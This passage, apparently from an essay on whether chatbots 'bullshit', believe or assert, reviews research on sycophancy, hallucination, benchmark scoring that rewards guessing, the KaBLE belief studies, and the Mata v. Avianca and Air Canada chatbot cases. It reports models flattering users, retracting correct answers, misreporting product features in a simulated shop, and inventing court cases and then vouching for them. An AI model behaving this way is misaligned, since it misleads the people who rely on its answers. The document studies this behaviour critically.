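Chain of thought did not significantly change the Bullshit Index, which for GPT-4o-mini was 0.952 without it and 0.955 with it. Liang and colleagues point out that the scores were already close to the maximum. This may be because the test included only cases in which the product had a known defect. A perfectly honest model would have given the same answer every time, and beliefs and claims can hardly correlate when the truth varies so little. The correlations printed beside these scores also seem to be ten times too large, since a correlation of −0.48 would give an index of 0.52. The increase of 0.285 in the shop is much better evidence, because the products there differed.

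### Sycophancy

Liang and colleagues count sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, as another form of bullshit. It fits Frankfurt's description well, since the answer depends partly on what the user wants to hear and less on what is true. Müller and colleagues cite a study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues that found sycophancy in five deployed assistants. They trace it to human ratings, because raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them.

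Sycophancy can also look like honesty. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) reproduces an exchange from October 2024 in which a chatbot said it was 3:47 p.m. in Tokyo. When the user pointed out that the chatbot had no access to the time, it apologised and agreed. It may have recognised its mistake, or it may just have gone along with the user. A tester could find out by also challenging correct answers, because a sycophantic model will take those back too.

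Training on human ratings doesn't always make models less truthful. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it has reduced hallucinations, including the repetition of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The effect may depend on whether raters can check an answer, since those who can't will favour whatever sounds best. Many raters can recognise a conspiracy theory, but the customers in the simulated shop couldn't see whether a television had the right kind of screen.

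### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination without mentioning indifference. They argue that a model would make false statements after pretraining even if every sentence in its training data were true.

They compare writing true statements with an easier task, which is to look at a statement and say whether it is valid. Let *V* be the set of valid responses and *E* the set of plausible errors. The test for this easier task draws half its items from the true training text and half at random from *E*. Any language model can take the test if we count it as answering "valid" whenever it gives a response a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

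error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

A model can fail the test in two ways. If it accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a fairly high probability, and so will sometimes write it. If it rejects a true statement, it gives too little probability to something the training text contains. The missing probability goes to other statements, and usually far more of these are false than true. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of its own output that the model would classify as valid and the share of the training text that it would classify as valid. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

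A person's birthday has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. "I don't know" also counts as valid, so |*V*|/|*E*| is 2/364, or about 0.005. If a model misjudges 10% of the statements on the test, at least 19.5% minus δ of what it writes about birthdays will be false.

Birthdays are hard for a model because they follow no pattern it could use to work out one it hasn't seen. To estimate how many it hasn't seen, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the animals in a survey belong to species that the survey recorded only once, then about a fifth of future sightings will probably be of new species. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may well remember the birthdays it saw once, but their number indicates how many others it never saw.

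The exact result subtracts some small terms, one of which depends on the amount of data. With a billion training examples, the guaranteed error rate is about 19%, minus δ, and with a million it is about 8%. The result also assumes that the facts are independent, which is roughly true of birthdays but not of chemistry.

Some errors do not come from gaps in a model's data. A model can miscount the letters in a word such as "strawberry" even though the answer is in the question. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 avoided such mistakes by spelling the word out. Models also repeat errors from their training text.

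Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable for every system. A database of questions and answers with a calculator attached, which outputs "I don't know" for everything else, would never hallucinate. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucination is mathematically unavoidable. One of its proofs lists all possible models and questions, and defines the correct answer to question *i* as something other than model *i*'s output. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. But a model that gets it wrong by declining to answer has not invented anything, so the two papers conflict only if failing to answer counts as hallucinating.

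### Exams that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give marks only for correct answers, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, and guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the other 40, the cautious model outputs "I don't know", and the other guesses and is right a quarter of the time. The guesser scores 70 and the cautious model 60, although the guesser has made 30 false statements and the cautious model none. A developer who wants to top the rankings will prefer the guesser.

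The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds *t*, a wrong answer should cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For a threshold of 75% that makes 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3.) With 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", a model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right can expect

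*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

points, which is positive only if *p* is above 0.75. At 60% confidence it would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, and at 90% it would gain 0.6. Under this rule the cautious model still scores 60, while the guesser scores 70 − 90 = −20.

Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used such penalties. Researchers have also used them in special tests of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues want them in the main benchmarks, because a few special tests can't outweigh the many others that reward guessing. But they argue from incentives, and did not train a model under the new scoring to see whether it hallucinated less.

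### Guessers and bullshitters

A student who guesses in an exam isn't indifferent to truth. She chooses the answer she thinks most likely to be right, but hides how unsure she is. The usual scoring similarly distinguishes true answers from false ones, but treats a false answer the same as an admission of ignorance.

DeVilling argues that the indifference lies in the reward, not the model, so there can be "bullshit without bullshitter". This avoids Fisher's worry about speakers, but he goes too far in saying that truth does not influence the reward, because raters reject falsehoods they recognise and automatic checks reward correct answers directly.

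His point about calibration is stronger. Suppose a model has 70% confidence in each of 50 answers and gets 35 of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, but if it states every answer flatly, its users will be wrong 30% of the time without any warning, even though the model has information about its own uncertainty. This is close to what Frankfurt described, because the individual answers mislead people less than the impression that the model is in a position to answer.

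For obscure birthdays, the statistical account replaces the philosophical one, because a missing fact and a habit of guessing are enough to explain the errors. The statistical account predicts that models will be right about Einstein's birthday and wrong about a stranger's, whereas a general indifference to truth would affect both equally. Kalai asked DeepSeek-V3 for his own birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different dates, all wrong.

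But rarity in the training data can't explain why the assistant in the simulated shop misreported the product's features, because those features were in its prompt. It also can't explain why a sycophantic model changes a correct answer to suit the user. Frankfurt's idea is useful in these cases because the model has the relevant information, but its statements depend too little on it.

But this evidence doesn't support the view that chatbots are indifferent by nature. If training can weaken the connection between a model's internal estimates and its claims, the connection must have existed before, and other training might strengthen it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater could reply that this connection isn't concern for the truth, because a program can't care about anything. That would be an objection in principle, and ChatGPT's false statements would not be evidence for or against it.

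### Remedies

Retrieval helps most with the rare facts that the statistical account identifies as the problem. It doesn't help with counting letters. Kalai and colleagues note that a model still has an incentive to guess when the search finds nothing useful, and it can also misread or ignore what it finds. Müller and colleagues add that a citation is easier to display than to verify, so retrieval may increase people's trust in a model more than the model's accuracy.

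Researchers can also detect guessing by asking the same question several times. One method, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of answers with meaning *i*. Three different birthdays give an *H* of log 3, or about 1.1, and three identical ones give 0. A system could withhold the answer or add a warning when *H* is high. The method can't detect when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, which can happen if the model has learnt a common misconception.

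Training a model to express its confidence would directly address DeVilling's complaint. The model might state an answer plainly when it is over 90% confident, qualify it at 70%, and say that it doesn't know when its confidence is low. The difficulty is again with the people who rate the model. DeVilling cites work by Owain Evans and colleagues in which rewarding models for saying "I don't know" made them more truthful but also made them seem less helpful.

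Any of these remedies can reduce errors by making a model refuse more questions, and a model that refused every question would make no errors. A fair comparison therefore needs both the error rate and the refusal rate, preferably at several confidence thresholds. The experiments in *Machine Bullshit* used models that developers have since replaced, so the results don't show how often current models mislead people or decline to answer.

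In a 2026 study by Müller and colleagues, 193 participants tried to provoke hallucinations in chatbots and rated the results on a scale from −1 to 1. Factual accuracy scored 0.34, the ability to verify sources 0.18, and freedom from deceptive presentation only 0.09. These scores reflect participants' impressions, and nobody checked whether the answers were true. But they suggest that participants were bothered more by how the chatbots presented their answers than by the errors.

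The charge of soft bullshit, or speech produced without concern for truth, describes chatbots' false statements without explaining them, since it applies equally to a chatbot that is always right. Frankfurt's account did give reason to expect that a system trained to please people would tell them what they want to hear, as commercial chatbots have done. But the statistics of the training data, not Frankfurt's account, explain why chatbots make more mistakes about a stranger's birthday than about Einstein's.

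## Telling what someone believes from what is true

In a study published in November 2025, when a user stated a false belief and asked whether he held it, many models often answered that he did not. This error differs from sycophancy, in which a chatbot goes along with its user's mistakes. The researchers concluded that language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from fact. If so, the models may lack the concept of belief, which the philosopher Donald Davidson argued a creature must have in order to believe anything. On his view, a model without that concept would have no beliefs. It would also know nothing, if knowing something includes believing it, as is usually held.

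### The idea of being wrong

Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, describes a man who believes there is a dragon in the closet, opens the door and is surprised to see no dragon. To be surprised, he has to recognise a difference between what he thought and what is there. Davidson argued that this recognition is part of having any belief, since a belief can be true or false and nobody can hold one without some grasp, however inarticulate, that it might be false.

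An earthworm that eats poison has made no mistake in this sense. The poison triggered its eating, and the worm had no view about what was edible. Davidson also imagined a robot built for survival, with sensors, defences and the ability to learn. The robot could go wrong only from the point of view of its designers, who gave it a purpose. A creature could even construct a map of its world without the idea that the map might be wrong. Davidson thought that only creatures that communicate with one another can acquire that idea, which rules out belief in animals without language.

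Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, sets out the argument roughly like this:

1. Anything that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
2. Anything that has the concept of belief has language.
3. So anything that has beliefs has language.

She objects that no single meaning of "the concept of belief" makes both premises true. It might mean the ability to attribute false beliefs to others. Psychologists test for this by telling a child a story in which one person puts an object away and leaves, and another person moves it. The child has to say where the first person will look. Most developmental psychologists think that children acquire this ability at about four. But children of two and three already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed". Hardly anyone would deny that they have beliefs, so premise 1 is false on this meaning.

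The concept might instead require only a sense that the world can differ from how one takes it to be, and surprise would be a sign of that sense. Premise 2 would then be doubtful, because babies seem to be surprised before they can talk. In an experiment by Karen Wynn, five-month-olds saw two toys go behind a screen, one after the other. They looked longer when the screen dropped to reveal one toy than when it revealed two. A defender of Davidson can answer that a baby may stare at something unexpected without thinking "I was wrong". That is a fair reply, but accepting it means that an observer can no longer use surprise to test for the concept. *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, which defends the view that animals can have simple thoughts, also calls this argument of Davidson's "uncompelling".

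Three-year-olds have beliefs but fail questions about false beliefs, so a language model's failure on such questions would not prove that it lacks beliefs. Success would not prove that it has them either, because answering questions about belief may not require having any.

### Thirteen thousand questions

Nobody can know something false, so "James knows that *p*" implies *p*, while "James believes that *p*" does not. Linguists call "know" a factive verb for this reason. A speaker who understands both verbs should treat them differently when *p* is false.

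Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, introduced a set of questions about such distinctions called KaBLE. The researchers started with 1,000 sentences on subjects such as history and medicine. Half were true, and half were versions with details changed to make them false. They put each sentence into 13 kinds of question, which makes 13,000 in all. One of the false sentences has Pope Urban III calling the First Crusade to take the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. (It was Urban II, and the rulers were Muslims.) With *X* for that sentence, the main types look like this:

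- Checking a fact: "I believe that *X*. Is it true that *X*?"
- Confirming the user's belief: "I believe that *X*. Do I believe that *X*?"
- Confirming someone else's belief: "Mary believes that *X*. Does Mary believe that *X*?"
- Nested knowledge: "James knows that Mary knows that *X*. Is it true that *X*?"

The answer to the first question is no, and the answer to the next two is yes. The last question is awkward when *X* is false, because anyone who accepts its premise should answer yes, but the premise can't be true.

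The version of the study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covered 24 models. Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* that GPT-4o confirmed 98.2% of users' true beliefs but only 64.4% of their false ones. DeepSeek-R1 confirmed over 90% of the true beliefs and 14.4% of the false ones. Newer models averaged 95% on other people's false beliefs, but 62.6% on the user's own. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that accuracy on third-person beliefs ("Mary believes...") was 1.6% lower for false beliefs than for true ones in newer models, and 15.5% lower in models from before May 2024.

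All these models are now old, and some of the results on knowledge are hard to interpret. Dolan reports that when the questions contained false claims to knowledge, the models rarely pointed out the contradiction. Even when they answered nested questions correctly, their reasoning was inconsistent. Sometimes they relied on the rule that knowledge implies truth, and sometimes they dismissed what James and Mary knew as irrelevant. A model with a firm grasp of "know" should have applied the rule every time.

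### Two ways to misread a question

The researchers interpret the errors about users' beliefs as a failure to separate belief from truth. But a model might separate the two and still misjudge what the user wants. People do not normally state a belief and then ask whether they hold it, so a listener might well take "Do I believe that?" as a clumsy way of asking "Am I right?"

DeepSeek-R1's score fits this second explanation. Each question offered three options (yes, no and undeterminable), so random guessing would have been right a third of the time. The model scored far lower, at 14.4%, which suggests that it was following a rule. It answered yes to over 90% of the true sentences and to few of the false ones, as one would expect if the question had been whether the sentence was true.

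The results for other people support the same conclusion. A model has to answer both that Mary believes the sentence about the First Crusade and that the sentence is false. The newer models usually managed both, since they also judged true and false sentences correctly about 91% of the time. A system with no concept of false belief should have had as much trouble with Mary as with the user. The evidence would be stronger if the correct answer to some questions about Mary were no, because a program that always printed "yes" would get a perfect score on the existing ones.

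Small changes of wording also affected accuracy. When the question became "Do I really believe that?", Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs fell from 94.2% to 63.6%. Dolan mentions that models may rely on superficial patterns. But in ordinary conversation people use "really" to ask the listener to challenge what someone has said, so the model may have been responding to a normal use of the word.

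Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT* collected comments from three researchers outside the project. Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School called the problem a "premature fact check". He thinks a system should first register the speaker's state of mind and then, if appropriate, correct the fact, whereas AI now "gets the data right, but fails the person". Josep Curto of the Open University of Catalonia said that models put their own store of facts ahead of the user's beliefs, which he considers unsafe in therapy or legal advice. Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid saw a deeper weakness, that models have trouble reliably telling conviction from truth. He linked it to the finding by Kalai and colleagues that tests reward guessing. That link seems doubtful, because an incentive to guess doesn't explain why a model would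 be right about Mary and wrong about the user.

### One added sentence

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, tested the two explanations. They put KaBLE's questions about the user's belief to ten models whose weights are public, including the Qwen 3.5 series from 2026. In some runs, they added a sentence telling the model that its job was to answer the question about the user's stated belief, "not fact checking". The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

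| Model | True beliefs | False beliefs | False beliefs, with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41 | 25 | 66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 92 | 35 | 87 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 85 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94 | 33 | 96 |

Newer models were not reliably better, since two of the three Qwen models did much worse than the older Llama 3.3 70B. But the one-sentence instruction nearly eliminated the problem in several models. Across all ten models and four verbs ("believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain"), it raised accuracy on false beliefs from 48.3% to 80.7%. A one-sentence instruction can't give a model a concept it lacks, so Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models were confused about the task.

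The added sentence also states that the question is about a belief, which might have raised accuracy by itself. Two other versions included the same statement. Accuracy rose only to 56.8% when the prompt also allowed the model to check facts, and fell to 37.2% when it told the model to check them. Most of the improvement therefore came from ruling out the fact check. But the correct answer was always yes, and Nguyen and Salim did not try questions such as "I believe *X*. Do I not believe *X*?" The instruction may have made some models more likely to answer yes without improving how they handle questions about belief.

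The models' written reasoning supports the diagnosis. A second model sorted a sample of 9,000 answers by the kind of reasoning in them, and 42.9% depended on whether the sentence was true. When the belief was false, those answers were right 25.1% of the time, and the other answers were right 75.8%. In the First Crusade example, Gemma 3 12B wrote that the question was whether the statement was true, listed the errors about Urban III and the Buddhists, and answered "no".

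The verb also made a large difference. Accuracy was 28 percentage points higher on true sentences than on false ones for "believe", and 50 points higher for "vaguely remember". For "seriously doubt", it was 14 points higher on false sentences. Fact-checking would produce this pattern, because a model that checks the facts would answer yes when someone is right to doubt a false sentence. The models also did well when users were up to 80% confident. At 100%, the accuracy of the five largest models on false sentences fell by between 18 and 48 points, perhaps because a person who is certain of something false seems more in need of correction.

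Some of the results still support the less charitable explanation. Even with the added sentence, accuracy on the four verbs was 94.5% for true beliefs and 80.7% for false ones, so whether a belief was true still affected answers that should not have depended on it. Much of this gap comes from smaller models. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

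### Stories, photographs and rain

Other experiments test whether models can represent false beliefs when the task doesn't invite them to correct anything. Many models can solve stories like those used to test four-year-olds, though *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) notes that in earlier studies they did worse than people and often failed after minor changes to the story. Rivière and Jones (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, followed two families of models through training. Success depended on model size and enough training, came relatively late in pretraining, and improved with post-training. But the word "thinks" made the models more likely to attribute a false belief to a character whose belief was true. They may have learnt this from people, who often say "she thinks" when they doubt that she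 is right.

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, studied how such stories are processed internally, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They found a group of attention heads that tracked whether a representation still matched the current state of the world. The same pattern appeared for photographs that no longer matched the scene, even though a photograph has no point of view. The model therefore seems to use a general mechanism for out-of-date representations, perhaps along with others specific to belief.

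Distinguishing what someone believes from what is true is part of what Davidson required. He also required a thinker to apply the distinction to its own beliefs and recognize that they might be wrong, which a photograph cannot do. Larger models can estimate how likely their own answers are to be right, which comes closer, though Davidson could reply that a reliable estimate is only another reading on the robot's instruments.

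The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting that it is raining presents the speaker as believing it. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested such sentences on 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5. Like people, the models overall judged them less sensible than ordinary sentences and more sensible than contradictions. The models were also much more likely to accept the sentence when the speaker was reading the first half from a worksheet and adding a comment. With reasoning switched on, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points, compared with 6 for an ordinary sentence in the same setting.

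Zheng and colleagues doubt that this comes from thinking about what Robin believes. The Qwen models and Haiku named Moore in more than 89% of their reasoning, so they may have been applying a rule from their training data. The researchers also asked the models what they would say in Robin's position if the evidence showed rain but she did not believe it. The models would only deny that it was raining. Yet when given the paradoxical sentence, they answered that a person in that position might have said it. Zheng and colleagues take the mismatch as evidence that the models do not reason about speakers. But someone who would never say the sentence can still work out who might, and on the researchers' own analysis the models were right that a person in that position could have said it.

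### Asking, adjusting and training

The simplest remedy is to tell the model whether the user wants a belief recorded or a fact checked. This suits a program that takes notes for a doctor, who may need to know the patient's mistaken idea about an illness. It is riskier as a general setting, because the same instruction could stop a model from correcting dangerous misinformation. Nguyen and Salim tested it only on single questions, not in longer conversations.

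They also tried a more direct method, reducing the model's attention to the disputed sentence while it wrote its answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on users' false beliefs from 59% to 71% and lowered accuracy in judging whether the false sentences were true only from 83% to 80%. This suggests that attention to the sentence causes some of the errors, but the method did little or nothing for most of the other models and made Llama 3.2 3B worse.

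Training might help a model work out which kind of answer someone needs. In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*, Zou, the KaBLE study's senior author, says that his group is looking at training objectives that reward collaboration with people, but that this work is at an early stage. He also warns that a model that forms a picture of its user may fall back on stereotypes.

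Davidson's argument did not predict the errors in KaBLE. A system without the concept of a false belief should make errors about everyone's false beliefs, but the newer models made them mainly about the user's. A habit of correcting people explains that difference and the effects of the verbs and the added sentence. It is a separate question whether a model that gets all these questions right has any beliefs of its own. The answer depends on a premise that babies and animals give good reason to doubt.

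## Invented court cases, an airline chatbot and who answers for a machine's words

People act on what chatbots tell them, whether or not chatbots believe anything. When the information is false, a court may have to decide who is responsible. In New York in 2023, two lawyers relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. In British Columbia in 2024, a tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misstated its refund rules. Both cases bear on another objection to language models, which holds that asserting something means answering for it and that a model cannot answer for anything.

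### Six decisions that no court had made

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses that deadline. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he had never used and assumed was "like a super search engine". He asked it to argue the point, then typed requests such as "show me more cases". It produced names, citations and extracts for decisions that did not exist.

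In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel describes some of the invented decisions. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* carries the names of three real judges. It starts as a claim over the death of George Varghese, turns into a claim by Anish Varghese about an overbooked flight, and breaks off without a conclusion. Another decision cites itself as precedent.

Schwartz could not practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading any of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of them. The court ordered LoDuca to produce copies, and he filed extracts that had come from ChatGPT. Schwartz had already looked for *Varghese* but could not find it. When he asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, it answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on two legal databases. He later told the court that this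 confirmed his suspicion that ChatGPT was responding "without regard for the truth". Philosophers who called ChatGPT's output bullshit a year later were making almost the same complaint.

Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm. He also made them write to Mata and to every judge named as the author of an invented opinion. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. But Rule 11 of the federal rules requires a lawyer who signs a filing to make a reasonable inquiry and certify that its legal arguments have a basis in law, and the duty continues for as long as the lawyer stands by them. Because the court had raised the matter itself, it could punish the lawyers only for bad faith. Castel found that LoDuca had acted in bad faith by signing without any inquiry, and Schwartz by keeping silent about the case he couldn't find. He also cited false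 statements, including LoDuca's claim that he was on holiday, when Schwartz was the one away. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted the problem when Avianca or the court first raised it.

### Ninety days to claim a refund

On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its message linked to a page stating that they could not. Moffatt bought tickets there and back at full price and applied for the reduced fare within a week. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not refund the difference.

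In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Christopher Rivers (2024) decided that this was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care, that it had carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The airline never explained this argument, which Rivers summarized as "in effect" making the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called it remarkable, since the chatbot was part of the website and the airline was responsible for everything there. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

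He ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. (He made two slips of $10 in the arithmetic. His own figures give damages of $670.88.)

The decision never specifies what kind of chatbot it was. Moffatt used it almost three weeks before ChatGPT was released, so the answer may have come from a script written by an Air Canada employee rather than from a language model. Barry Sookman (2024), in a commentary also titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the ruling as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The case is therefore poor evidence of how language models fail, but its reasoning about responsibility applies equally to them.

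### Standing behind a statement

If a colleague tells you that a meeting is at three, you can ask how she knows. If the meeting turns out to be at four, she should take her statement back. According to the commitment account, which goes back to Charles Sanders Peirce and which Brandom developed, taking on these obligations is what makes her words an assertion. An actor who speaks the same line on stage takes on none of them. The objection to language models then goes as follows:

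1. To assert something is to take on a commitment to defend it or withdraw it.
2. Only something that others can hold to a commitment can take one on.
3. Nobody can hold a language model to anything.
4. So language models do not assert anything.

ChatGPT appeared to defend *Varghese* when Schwartz questioned it, and chatbots apologise readily when users correct them. Critics can answer that a chatbot has nothing to lose in either case, unlike Schwartz and LoDuca, who had money and reputations at stake. Castel declined to order the two lawyers to apologise because "a compelled apology is not a sincere apology".

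In *AI Assertion*, the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn set two conditions for a system to make assertions. Its outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. They argue that a model with only pretraining fails the first condition. Further training for correctness may allow a model to meet it, but such a model still fails the second. Developers do retrain models that give bad answers, which looks a little like a sanction. A defender of the objection can reply that retraining is only a repair, like recalibrating a thermometer. That reply assumes that nothing matters to the model itself. Counting the model's errors could not confirm or refute that assumption, so the objection is an in-principle one.

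Premise 2 also seems too strong. A dying man who names his killer can't be punished or questioned later, but he has surely asserted something. One could say that he belongs to a community whose members normally answer for their words. That again raises the question of what it takes for a model to belong to a community, which Mandelkern and Linzen left open about reference.

Philosophers have also proposed alternatives to premise 1. Some hold that to assert something is to express a belief, in which case whether a model can assert depends on whether it has beliefs. Timothy Williamson holds that assertion is the speech act governed by the rule that one should say only what one knows. On his view, a critic who denies that models assert would need to show that the rule doesn't apply to them, because a model could break the rule and still be subject to it.

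Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne take a middle position in *Chatting with bots*. They propose a category of proto-assertion, for statements that do some but not all of what asserting involves, and they think chatbots' statements belong in it. The category is based on how children learn to assert. A toddler who points at a fox and says "doggy" has told her parents something, and they correct her, but they don't hold her responsible as they would an adult.

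One advantage of this view is that researchers can test parts of it. A system that kept its commitments within a conversation would remember what it had said and accept what followed from it. It would withdraw a claim when someone produced good evidence against it, and keep the claim when someone merely objected. Sycophantic models fail the last of these tests, and ChatGPT in 2023 failed to withdraw the invented case *Varghese*. Newer models could do better on all of these tests and still lose nothing when their claims are false.

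### Speaking for the company

A press secretary who announces that the president will veto a bill makes the announcement on the president's behalf. Philosophers call this proxy assertion, and some apply the idea to chatbots. On this view, Air Canada made an assertion to Moffatt through the chatbot, which itself asserted nothing. Those who hold this view can therefore accept the objection and still hold the airline responsible for the statement.

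It fits Rivers's reasoning well. He treated the chatbot's message as the airline's own representation and thought it made no difference whether such information came from a chatbot or a static page. A press secretary usually knows what the president wants to announce, whereas nobody at an airline approves each sentence that a language model produces. But companies also let sales staff answer questions in their own words, and a customer can reasonably treat those answers as the company's. An airline that puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about its fares invites customers to treat the chatbot's answers in the same way.

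The proxy view is much less convincing for *Mata*. OpenAI offered ChatGPT as a general-purpose tool, so it would be strange to say the company had told Schwartz that *Varghese* existed. The lawyers were the audience at that point, so they hadn't said so either. If the objection is right, perhaps nobody asserted that the case existed until LoDuca signed the brief. From then on he was answerable for the claim, just as he would have been if Schwartz had invented the case. Rule 11 requires much the same of a lawyer as the commitment account requires of a speaker, and none of the lawyers ever asked to withdraw the brief.

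A company can be liable without having asserted anything, as a carmaker is for faulty brakes. Someone can therefore accept that Air Canada should pay without accepting the proxy view, although the legal ground Rivers chose does require a representation by the airline.

### Reasons to believe what one hears

Most of what people know comes from others, and philosophers disagree about why being told something is a reason to believe it. Richard Moran defends the assurance view, which holds that the hearer has a reason to believe a claim because the speaker vouches for it, taking responsibility for its truth. A footprint, by contrast, is evidence whatever anyone intends by it. If a language model cannot vouch for anything, it cannot give anyone the kind of reason Moran describes.

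The reliability view requires only that a source be a good guide to the truth. Jennifer Lackey imagines a teacher who believes in creationism but teaches evolution accurately because it is her job. Her pupils can learn about evolution from her, though she does not believe what she says. If a speaker can pass on knowledge without believing it, a model's lack of belief need not matter either, provided its record is good enough.

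Rivers found Moffatt's trust reasonable without any evidence about how often the chatbot was right. That finding fits the assurance view if we treat Air Canada as vouching for what the chatbot said. Someone who favours reliability can also defend the ruling, on the grounds that airlines' websites are usually right about their own fares and Moffatt had no reason to think the chatbot was an exception.

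Both views also count against Schwartz. On the assurance view, asking ChatGPT to confirm that *Varghese* was real could not help, because nobody was vouching for either of its answers. On the reliability view, he knew of no record that would justify trusting ChatGPT, and his failed search for the case was evidence against trusting it. LoDuca had the word of a man he had worked with for over 25 years, which would normally be enough on either view. But he knew that Schwartz was unfamiliar with federal law, and Castel held that against him. A person's or a model's good record in one area doesn't automatically carry over to another.

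The two views differ over a model that is nearly always right. On the reliability view, its users can learn from it as they would from a knowledgeable person. Moran can accept that they learn from it, but only as they would from a thermometer. If the model is wrong, they have lost some information, but nobody has broken their word to them. In practice, the assurance view helps more with assigning blame than with deciding what to believe.

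How reliable a model has to be depends on how people use it. Small error rates add up over a long brief, as they did over the moves of the Tower of Hanoi. If each citation has an independent 1% chance of being false, a brief with 30 citations has a 26% chance of containing at least one false citation. A student who wants one useful case may accept that error rate, but a lawyer who files the brief unchecked should not.

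### Making someone answer

Holding companies liable for their chatbots answers the objection in practice, because someone can then be held to the chatbot's words. This liability has limits, since Rivers's ruling required carelessness, and a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might not have to pay for a rare mistake. Air Canada also pointed to its contract terms and lost on that point because it did not supply a copy of them. A company that did supply its terms might have done better.

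The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. The damage can be death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), or the loss of property or data, with exceptions for professional use. Purely financial loss does not count, so the directive would not help someone in Moffatt's position or a litigant whose lawyer had cited invented cases.

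It is also unclear how far the directive covers harm caused by what a chatbot says. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a reader who was hurt after following a newspaper column's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, instead of minutes. The court ruled, under the old directive, that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Under the new directive's preamble, information is likewise not a product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, courts would have to decide whether the software was defective or merely supplied false information. Product liability fits the objection rather well because it makes a company pay without treating the output as anyone's assertion, but for the same reason it may not cover false statements.

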